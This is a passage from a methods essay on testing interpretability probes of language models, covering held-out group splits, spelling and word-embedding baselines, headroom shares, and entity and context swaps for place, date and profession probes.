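Gurnee and Tegmark also reduced how much the probe could memorize by training it on a small number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. These probes had 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they added components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than R². They conclude that space and time account for enough of the variance to appear among the top dozen components, and that the later components help the probe convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years.

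This is good evidence against memorization by the probe. Barenholtz similarly found that 300 components gave an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both on the full activations. Neither result is much evidence against membership features. Country codes accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in Barenholtz's activations, so country membership should also be prominent in the top components.

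Word statistics can also produce the difference between rank correlation and R². Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two years or places occur together depends only on the distance between them. They prove that the principal components of word embeddings are then waves along the timeline or across the map. In their experiments with years, each shorter wave made a linear probe's predictions more precise. The first few components can therefore give the rough order, but a probe needs many more to predict the exact values.

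### Choosing the group

Ecologists have dealt with this problem for longer. Nearby forests resemble each other, much as towns in one country do. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend first finding the scale at which the data depend on each other and then making the groups at least that large. Nearly all the variance in latitude lies between countries, so a held-out group should be at least a country.

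Holding out a group as large as the Americas removes most western longitudes from the training data, so the probe has to extrapolate and may fail even if the model represents longitude well. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) compares splits in a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin. Random splits overestimated performance when the training points were clustered, and splits into large blocks underestimated it unless the biomass model had to predict for a new region. Linnenbrink and colleagues treat interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum and argue that the split should match the intended use. A random split is enough to support the claim that a probe can fill in missing towns on a map, but the claim that the model has a general latitude feature requires holding out at least whole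 countries. Linnenbrink and colleagues also note that modeling for explanation probably calls for tests that force extrapolation, which is relevant to probing because claims about what a model represents are explanations.

No single group size is right, so it makes sense to try several, as Roberts and colleagues suggest. In their model of where Douglas firs grow, errors were no longer correlated beyond about 220 km, but accuracy kept falling as they moved the test areas much farther away. For a latitude probe, one could hold out countries, then regions, then continents, and also squares of a grid that ignores borders, since the membership features may not follow them. A probe that relies on a hierarchy of these features would still work when small groups are held out but fail when large ones are. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the Llama-2 probe did worse than guessing the average,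 although extrapolation may be part of the reason.

For a categorical attribute, the held-out group has to differ from the label. A probe that predicts countries can't learn to predict "Norway" if Norway is missing from its training data. The researcher can hold out rivers instead, or hold out countries when the label is the continent.

All of these splits withhold data only from the probe, and the language model was still trained on text about Sweden. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that withholds parts of a city from the language model's fine-tuning.

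### Reading a partial drop

Most real results will be partial drops, and some of the drop may come from something other than membership features. For example, holding out one of New York's five boroughs also leaves less data for training. Removing the same number of random places instead shows how much of the drop comes from having less data.

The baseline needs to be tested on the same split as the probe. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict how well language learners write. On held-out collections of texts, the probes' average agreement with the true grades fell by about a third, from 0.587 to 0.379, but their lead over the baseline fell by about 70%, from 0.141 to 0.043. The drop in agreement alone makes the probes look moderately robust, but the drop in their lead suggests that most of what they added over the baseline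 was specific to the collections they were trained on.

If a probe places all of held-out Sweden 15 degrees too far south but keeps the Swedish towns in order, it may still be reading latitude. To check, a researcher can subtract the country's average from both the predictions and the true latitudes, then correlate what is left. A probe that uses only country and continent features gives every Swedish town the same prediction, so it can't put the towns in order. Features for Swedish provinces don't help either, because they were also absent from the probe's training data. A clear correlation within held-out countries therefore requires a feature that varies with latitude across countries, which could be latitude itself or a cue like cold climate.

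## Comparing the probe with what the text alone predicts

A latitude probe may be reading climate, spelling or some other cue that varies with latitude. Holding out countries doesn't rule out a cue that works the same way in every country. To measure how well the cue predicts latitude on its own, a researcher can train a second predictor on it, without the language model, and test that predictor on the same held-out entities as the probe. If the probe scores no higher than the second predictor, its score is no evidence that the model adds anything to the cue.

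### The share of headroom recovered

Garg expresses the comparison as

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the scores are R² for numbers such as coordinates and accuracies for categories. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between floor and ceiling. A share of 0 means that the probe did no better than the simple inputs, and a share of 1 means that it recovered everything the input determines.

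For world places, the simple inputs were counts of every sequence of two to four characters in the name. Garg fitted ridge regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and a neural network to these counts and kept whichever did best on validation data. This gave the floor of 0.61. The ceiling is unknown, because finding a location from a name takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply, so Garg sets it to 1. For the largest Llama-2 model, the share is then

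(0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.301 / 0.39 ≈ 0.77.

Both reference points are uncertain. The figure of 0.77 is too low if the true ceiling is below 1, perhaps because several towns share a name, and too high if a better predictor could score above 0.61 from the spellings.

| Dataset | Spelling floor, R² (95% interval) | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
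| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.21 | 0.54 |

With the 7B model, the probes for historical figures and for songs, films and books have almost the same R², 0.785 and 0.788, but the probe for historical figures recovers less than half of its headroom, while the other recovers three quarters. Garg suggests that the floor for songs, films and books is low because the split keeps all of a creator's works on the same side, so spelling cues from one creator's titles don't help with another's.

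The New York City scores give little reason to think that the models have a map of the city. The 7B model's R² of 0.22 is below the floor, and the 70B model's 0.36 lies within the floor's 95% interval. A score can fall below the floor if the activations contain the spelling cues in a form that a linear probe can't fully use. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form spatial models of a city, since the largest one did best, but Garg points out that they may just make better use of the borough names and numbers in the strings.

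The ceiling matters most when the data change. In an experiment where the exact ceiling could be computed, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on data with relatively more measurement noise. The R² of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The noisier data contained less information about the precision, so the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it, so the lower R² is not evidence of a worse representation.

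### When the conversation gives the answer away

Predictions from the text alone can be so accurate that a probe has almost no room to beat them. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They trained probes to read these attributes from Llama-2-Chat's activations, and took the probes' accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 as evidence that Llama-2-Chat builds an internal model of its user.

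Garg trained a classifier on counts of words, word pairs and character sequences in the same conversations, and its accuracy was 0.92 to 0.98. The probes meant for reading the attributes all scored within the 95% interval of this baseline, and those meant for steering the model all scored below it. The classifier had nearly the same accuracy with the user's turns alone, so the cues were in what the role-played users wrote. Some of those cues came from the writing style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

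Comparing the raw scores makes more sense here than using the formula for the share of headroom, because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08. With so little headroom, a gender probe two points above the floor recovers about a quarter of it, while an education probe one point below the floor gets about minus a quarter.

Llama-2-Chat may still have a model of its user. The conversations were meant to reveal the attribute, so any method that uses their text would predict it well. A more informative test would use conversations in which the attribute can be inferred from the meaning of what the user says but not from characteristic wording.

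### Conditional probing and untrained networks

Subtracting the floor can underrate a model. Suppose that the activations had lost every spelling cue but contained the exact latitudes of the places whose names are misleading. A probe might then score below the spelling floor, although the activations would supply exactly what the spellings lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives only the baseline *B*, the other receives *B* and the activations *H* joined into one longer vector, and the result is

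gain = score(*B* and *H*) − score(*B*).

The activations then lose nothing for lacking information that *B* already has.

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first layer is better than its second for part-of-speech probes only because word identity is easier to read there. Hewitt and colleagues settled this with conditional probing, using the model's input embeddings, which don't depend on context, as the baseline. Under simple subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits of information about broad part-of-speech tags and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the difference disappeared. It also showed that in RoBERTa, a larger model, part-of-speech information missing from the input embeddings lasted into much deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested.

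The two methods should nearly agree for place probes. When Barenholtz appended static embeddings to Llama-2's activations, the R² for coordinates rose by at most 0.01. The activations evidently already contained what a linear probe could use from the static embeddings, so simple subtraction would penalize them very little for missing information.

Another common baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Its activations still reflect which tokens are in the input, and Garg cites earlier findings that probes on untrained networks can reach high accuracy. If a probe does better on the trained model, training contributed something, but that may be word associations rather than facts or concepts. Static embeddings are a more demanding baseline because they contain word associations, which an untrained network lacks.

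### Maps from word statistics

The idea that a map can be recovered from word statistics is older than language model probes. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took samples of three to five million words from each of three US newspapers and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. They compressed these counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word and measured how similar the vectors for 50 large US cities were. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a plane, to turn each newspaper's similarities into a map. The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

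This procedure builds the map without using the true coordinates, so the map can't come from memorizing them. However, *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) notes that the map contains only relative positions and doesn't show which way is north. A probe gets the orientation and scale from its training labels.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained a standard regression model on word vectors to predict attributes of countries and cities, with 30% less error than their baseline. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared static embeddings with language models, using 3,527 cities. Neural-network probes on Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings, had an average error in kilometers 67% lower than probes trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 59% for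 the larger version of BERT, the best of the language models, and 42% for GPT-2. With linear probes, the larger BERT did slightly better than Word2Vec, with a reduction of 56% compared with 50%. These language models therefore had no clear advantage over word statistics in geography, although Barenholtz's results show that Llama-2 does.

Karkada and colleagues explain why these cues are hard to remove. They deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from Wikipedia word statistics, and the month embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. This happened because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August", and enough such words together put the months in order. They argue that the same applies to geography. They also found similar patterns of variation across the map of US states in word embeddings, text embeddings and language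 models, which suggests that language models get some of their geometry from these statistics.

### Static embeddings against Llama-2

Barenholtz compared static embeddings with language models on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, using the same training and test split. He averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained a ridge regression on these averages. With three widely used sets of static embeddings, R² averaged over latitude and longitude was 0.50 (GloVe), 0.56 (Word2Vec) and 0.59 (fastText). His own probe on Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 on the places with a GloVe vector.

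Part of this difference could come from ambiguous names. The word "Paris" has a single vector that mixes the French capital, the town in Texas and people called Paris. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each entity with a Wikipedia article. The table gives his results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
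| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Llama-2's result depends heavily on the choice of floor. With GloVe as the floor and a ceiling of 1, Llama-2 recovers (0.89 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 79% of the headroom for latitude. With the entity vectors as the floor, it recovers (0.89 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79) = 48%. For historical figures' year of death, Llama-2's R² of 0.82 is barely higher than the entity vectors' 0.80.

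The entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large, an advantage of the language models that R² alone doesn't show. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can cancel out many good ones. Pythia's probe presumably makes more of these very bad predictions, though it is usually more accurate. Reporting the median error alongside R² would reveal such differences in other studies too.

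Most of the language models' advantage over averaged word vectors arises in the layers after the input embeddings, not simply from having all the tokens of a name. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input embeddings over the whole name, R² was only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for the static embeddings.

Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of eastern or western place names, to find out which associations the static probes could be using. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Removing the directions spanned by country names lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, from 0.47, about three times the drop from removing those spanned by comparable random words. Country names therefore matter, but most of the signal survived without them,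 much as the circle of months did.

An early version of the study shows how unstable these results can be in small samples. With about 100 cities, only about 20 of them in the test set, R² for GloVe and Word2Vec ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. On the much larger released dataset, the same embeddings got 0.47 to 0.57. For population, Liétard and colleagues used 3,527 cities and found that a linear probe on Word2Vec reduced the squared error by 63% compared with shuffled labels. In the early version, the population probes did worse than guessing the average, and it concluded that population can't be recovered from static embeddings. Those probes probably failed because they had 300-dimensional vectors and only about 80 training cities.

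### How much of the advantage is sorting by country

The average for each place's true country predicts longitude with an R² of 0.97 and latitude with an R² of 0.96. Barenholtz tested whether the Llama-2 probe gains anything from finer distinctions by replacing each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences within countries had added more error than information. For historical figures, replacing each predicted year of death with the average for the figure's true century also raised R², from 0.78 to 0.94.

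Llama-2's predictions put places within a country in roughly the right order more often than chance. Over all the test places with a GloVe vector, the correlation within countries was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Since GloVe's predictions have almost no correct order within countries, the simple word associations it captures can't explain the order in Llama-2's. Barenholtz argues that a map should support this kind of ordering, and that the language models gain least there. The gain in R² is tiny because so little of the variance lies within countries.

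The ordinary probe also misses some of the order within countries. After removing country information, Barenholtz trained a probe that had within-country correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The ordinary probe probably does worse because its weights are fitted mainly to separate countries, since nearly all the variance is between them. Removing the remaining static-embedding structure as well lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Word associations therefore account for part of the order within countries, but most of it remains without them.

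On held-out continents, the other representations also did worse than guessing the average. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors. With the Americas held out, the Llama-2 probe's median error in longitude was 152 degrees. Since this test requires extrapolation, the failure is weak evidence about whether the model has a map.

The test on dates is fairer, since most of the held-out periods have training data on both sides. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five equal groups by year of death and held out one at a time. For the three middle groups, Llama-2's median errors were between 97 and 133 years, compared with 156 to 183 for GloVe. Over all five groups, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. On a random split, the entity vectors did almost as well as Llama-2. Llama-2's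 lead here is therefore some evidence that it represents time more consistently than static associations do, though an R² of 0.19 is far from an accurate timeline.

### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims about feelings. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) found a direction in 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from matched controls. On one of their two sets of sentences, averaged static vectors separated the descriptions from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, and the best keyword baseline scored 0.73. The static vectors were much worse at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences, scoring 0.66 to 0.71, while the direction separated the two in every language model.

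Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication set with 12 emotions. Averaged static vectors picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Words about losing a job and facing arrest, for example, are enough to suggest desperation. On a set of Reddit comments, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the static vectors' AUROC by only about one point. Banning the word for a concept therefore does little to keep a probe from reading associations.

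Both original studies also changed the models' output by steering them with these directions. Static embeddings produce no output, so the baseline doesn't affect that evidence.

### Why the floors lead to different conclusions

Garg concludes that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the R² on world and US places, and that most of the rest reflects information beyond the names. Barenholtz concludes that the same kind of score can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. These conclusions are compatible because the two baselines use different cues. Garg's predictor learns only from spellings and the probe's training labels, so it can't learn that Bergen often occurs near "fjord". If Llama-2 has learned that association, the resulting accuracy counts as an improvement over the baseline. Barenholtz's static embeddings are learned from billions of words of text,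 so the association is already part of the baseline, and only what Llama-2 adds beyond it counts as an improvement.

The spelling floor of 0.61 is slightly higher than the 0.50 to 0.59 from averaged word vectors, even though it uses no outside text. This is possibly because Garg allowed nonlinear predictors and Barenholtz didn't, and because fragments like "ville" carry over to rare names, for which word vectors are poor or missing. Neither study combined spelling with associations, so a floor that included both might be higher than either.

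The entity vectors are a different kind of floor because each one already belongs to a known place, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. They are also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the dataset's places. They exist for only 89% of the places, and those places are easier for every representation. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can produce most of the score once the entity is known, not as a fair competitor to Llama-2.

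Wikipedia2Vec embeddings are also close to a pure case of entity lookup, because they are a table with one stored vector per entity. A single linear probe reads coordinates from these vectors with an R² of 0.79 on thousands of held-out entities, which shows that entities can share a format without a model that computes anything about the place. But a language model that had memorized its facts in the same way would still have geographic information, so this result is a stronger objection to the claim that Llama-2 has a world model than to the claim that it encodes where places are.

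The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, from 2023. Probes on larger models may order places within countries better or generalize to new continents, but finding out requires comparing them with the baseline. His static baseline could also be improved, since it averages the vectors of the words in a name and so ignores their order.

There appears to be no published reply to Barenholtz yet, and some recent work still treats decodable time and place as evidence of grounded representations. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtract the embeddings of early texts from those of late ones to get a time axis, then rank other texts along it. Their control builds the axis from randomly chosen texts, which should give a correlation near zero. This shows that the ordering isn't an accident of high-dimensional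 space, but it doesn't test whether vocabulary is enough to date a text. One of their datasets, presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019, contains plenty of datable words. In the early version of his study, Barenholtz got a similar axis from static vectors. A city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" had a correlation of 0.61 with its latitude.

Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's score and, where there is no single right choice, reporting a series of floors that each add more information. For a place probe, the series could start with spelling, add averaged word vectors, and then add entity vectors. Researchers should also report the score from the true country as a reference, although it uses a label that neither the probe nor the model receives. Barenholtz adds that researchers should describe the kind of lead a probe has as well as its size,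 since a model can beat a floor just by sorting places into countries more accurately. He suggests testing items whose described location or date differs from what readers would expect from their names and the surrounding words, to separate the property from its usual associations.

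## Swapping entities and contexts

Most texts about Serena Williams mention tennis. A probe for "this person is an athlete" can label these texts correctly from her name or from the rest of the text, and its score won't show which it used. An entity swap puts names into texts where they don't normally occur, such as Serena Williams in a story about a dentist, so that the name and the rest of the text point to different labels.

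### The two-by-two design

The researcher takes a text about one entity and writes three variants, which change the context, the entity, or both. The new entity should have a different value of the probed property, and the new context should state a different value. A probe follows identity if its predictions depend on who the entity is, and it follows the concept if they depend on whether the property holds in the text.

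| | Same context | Different context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same entity | Both kinds of probe keep their prediction | Identity: stays the same. Concept: changes |
| Different entity | Identity: changes. Concept: stays the same | Both kinds of probe change their prediction |

A test can distinguish a probe that reads memorized facts about entities from one that reads a general concept only if it changes either the entity or the context and keeps the other fixed. An ordinary test set can't distinguish them because the entity and the context nearly always agree in ordinary text.

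Swapping entities and contexts tests whether a value comes from the entity or the context, but it doesn't test how the model represents that value. A probe whose output follows the entity's identity may therefore still read a general concept feature.

The test entities have to be absent from the probe's training data, or the test will confuse what the probe memorized with what the model memorized. The probe also has to read an activation that comes after the relevant text. In "Serena Williams is a dentist", the model has not reached "dentist" when it processes "Williams", so a probe at that token can only pick up who she is. The text should name her again at the end so that the probe can read the later mention.

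### A hypothetical athlete probe

Suppose a researcher trains three probes on ordinary texts about famous people, half of them athletes. The test texts are about other famous athletes and people with invented names. Each text describes its subject either as an athlete or as a member of another profession who has never played a sport, since a dentist, for example, can also be an athlete. These accuracies, in percent, are made up, and a prediction is correct if it matches the text's description.

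| Test text | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous athlete, described as an athlete | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| Famous athlete, described as something else | 6 | 92 | 41 |
| Unknown name, described as an athlete | 9 | 90 | 88 |
| Unknown name, described as something else | 95 | 94 | 93 |

Probe A follows the person's identity, labeling famous athletes as athletes 97% of the time when the text matches their profession and 94% of the time when it doesn't. Its results for unknown names are less informative because, without a stored profession, it defaults to "not an athlete". Famous musicians described as athletes would test the same conflict in the other direction.

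Probe B follows the text, but it may only be responding to words like "tennis". To check, the researcher can write a text about a swimmer and her sister, who is a dentist, and run the probe at each name. A probe that relies on sports words will label both women as athletes.

Probe C uses both the model's memory and the text. Changing the text lowers the share of people it labels as athletes from 88% to 7% for unknown names, but only from 97% to 59% for famous athletes. The model may have one athlete direction that it uses for information from either source, or it may have two directions, which the probe adds together because its training texts always contained both kinds of information. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher can train a second probe on famous names alone, so that the model has to supply the profession from memory, and test it on unknown names whose profession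 is in the text. The second probe will succeed only if the two sources share a direction.

### Kinds of swap

| Swap | What stays the same | What it controls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another real entity of the same type | The rest of the text | Cues in the rest of the text |
| An invented name | The rest of the text | Facts the model has stored about the entity |
| An alias or misspelling | The entity and its attributes | The spelling of the name |
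| A context that contradicts a known fact | The entity and its name | Agreement between memory and text |
| A consistent relabeling of a whole domain | The relations between the values | Memorized pairs of items and values |

A weakness of swapping in another real entity is that the new name brings its own cues. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that when BERT was asked for the native language of French-speaking actors, it answered French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez.

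To measure how much this kind of guessing helps, Poerner and colleagues filtered LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. One filter removed questions whose answer is part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. The other asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggests, and removed the question if the right answer was among its top three guesses. The smaller BERT model's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. When they replaced each name with the entity's Wikipedia2Vec vector, converted to BERT's input format, accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The original BERT had therefore relied much more on the look of the names. The nine-point drop may overstate this, since the second filter also removes facts that BERT has stored about people with typical names.

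### Aliases and misspellings

A probe that gives the same prediction for "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" isn't relying on the spelling. If it gives different predictions, the cause may be the model rather than the probe, because a model can retrieve a fact about someone under one name but not under another.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that this happens often. They asked Pythia-12B the same questions using an entity's main name and other names that redirect to the same Wikipedia article. In 23.7% of 14,489 pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong. This figure understates the problem, because the model was wrong both times in nearly half of the pairs. Their counts imply that when the model was right with the main name, it was wrong with the other name about 40% of the time.

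They then built a larger dataset, RedirectQA, and tested 13 models on it. Changing the accents, punctuation or capital letters in a name mattered least, using an alias or abbreviation mattered most, and common errors such as misspellings were generally in between. But the models don't seem to store facts separately for each name. Pythia-12B's accuracy correlated with how often an entity occurred in the training data under any name, even after controlling for the frequency of the name in the question (0.14). The correlation with the frequency of that name, controlling for the entity's frequency, was only 0.07.

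In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured whether activations for mentions of the same entity cluster together and apart from those for other entities, using a score where 1 means perfect separation. They gave each of five models every sentence twice and used the activation from the second mention, so that it could reflect the whole sentence. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names, such as Georgia (the country or the US state), and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names.

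In Llama-2-7B, the score for entities with several names rose from 0.3 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers. A probe could therefore fail an alias test at one layer and pass it at another. Scores were also lower for entities whose names look completely different from each other. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2-7B scored about 0.5.

These results show that some directions separate entities, but not that those directions dominate the activations. Sakata and colleagues first reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. This reduction was justified because random vectors scored close to zero in a few dimensions but nearly perfectly in thousands.

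Before an alias test, a researcher should ask the model for the entity's attribute using each name and keep only the names for which it answers correctly. If the probe fails on those names, it probably depends on the name's spelling.

### Contexts that contradict a known fact

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer to a question wherever it appeared in the accompanying passage. A passage might then say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the question would ask whom it fought in World War I. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated the memorization ratio

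*M* = *pₒ* / (*pₒ* + *pₛ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of answers that match the original fact and *pₛ* is the share that match the substitute.

A T5 language model fine-tuned on the Natural Questions dataset had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% if the answer had occurred in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% if it hadn't. Most of the answers the model recalled therefore came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Adding passages with swapped answers to the fine-tuning data reduced the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%, so fine-tuning can change how often a model's recall overrides the text.

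It was also much rarer in later studies. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two datasets for a model trained to read several passages at once. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting text at least 94% of the time.

The same ratio works for a probe, with *pₒ* as the share of predictions that match the stored value and *pₛ* as the share that match the text. It leaves out predictions that match neither, so those need a separate count. It is also not very informative for entities the model never learned about, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, because the model has no stored answer to return. Researchers should also compare the probe's predictions with the model's own answers. If the model still answers that Serena Williams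 is an athlete despite the text, a probe that agrees is reading the model correctly.

Clumsy substitutions can make it look as if the model or the probe ignores the text. Longpre and colleagues judged 98% of the original passages they graded fluent, compared with 84% of those with a substitute of the same type and 16% of those with a substitute of a different type, such as "the United Nations" for Saint Peter at the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a number or date, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. It may have been reasonable for the model to rely less on such passages. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed contradicting text 96% of the time when it was fluent.

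Even an irrelevant passage can change what a model retrieves. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that models disregarded an answer they knew in over 60% of cases when any context was present, relevant or not. If a dentist story lowers an athlete probe's score, the researcher should therefore check whether a weather story of the same length lowers it as much.

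### Invented entities and states given only in the text

If an entity's name is invented, the model has no stored facts about it, so the probe has to rely on the text or on the name's resemblance to real names. Unnamed objects, like "the third beaker", serve the same purpose.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used such objects to test whether models track changes that a text implies. In one dataset, Alchemy, the text describes several beakers of colored liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. In the other, TextWorld, a player moves objects around in a text adventure. Linear probes on the models BART and T5 predicted the final state of each object. The table gives the percentage of objects, or pairs of objects, for which every prediction was correct.

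| | Alchemy | TextWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing the object's most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The T5 probe closes 30% of the gap between the highest baseline and 100% in Alchemy, and 83% of it in TextWorld. Memorized facts about entities can't explain these gains, because the state of a beaker differs from one text to the next.

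Li and colleagues also tested whether the information is tied to the right object, by reading the state of one object from a mention of another. This is the same check as running the athlete probe on both sisters. In Alchemy, the result was barely better than guessing the most frequent state. In TextWorld, accuracy fell only 1.4 points for T5 (94.6% to 93.2%) and 2.4 points for BART. The TextWorld activations may contain the state of the whole room at every mention. If so, a good score there doesn't show that the model links each property to the right object.

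Two recent designs make it easy to rule out memorization. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses pairs of documents that differ only in the made-up value of one fact, such as a date or name. It also verifies that the model answers questions about the invented entities at chance level without the document. *Legible Failures* (2026) draws new attribute values for every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading memorized values.

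Invented entities may also make the model worse at understanding the text. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, places, dates and other numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious ones. Its rules kept events in the same order and totals equal to the sum of their parts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the entities, all nine models did worse with the fictitious versions, even though the text contained everything they needed. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. The models rarely gave the real-world answer, so they weren't simply reciting facts.

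If a probe's accuracy falls by ten points on invented names, the model may have processed those texts less well. A researcher can check by testing how accurately the model answers questions about the same texts.

### Relabeling a whole domain

The swaps so far change one entity or one fact at a time. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) changes every value in a domain at once while keeping the relations between them. For example, a person told that east is now called "north" can work out that west must be "south". A model that has learned how the directions relate should manage this too, but one that has memorized each direction separately should not.

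They gave GPT-3 examples from one part of a domain and asked it to name points in another part. For colors, the examples paired color names with RGB codes, the three numbers that define a color on a screen. The prompt contained mostly shades of one color, and the model was tested on shades of others. They repeated the test after rotating all the codes, which preserves the distances between colors, and after assigning the names at random, which breaks the link between names and distances. The table shows how often the right name was among the model's three most probable answers.

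| Domain | Original | Relations preserved | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Compass directions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Colors | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

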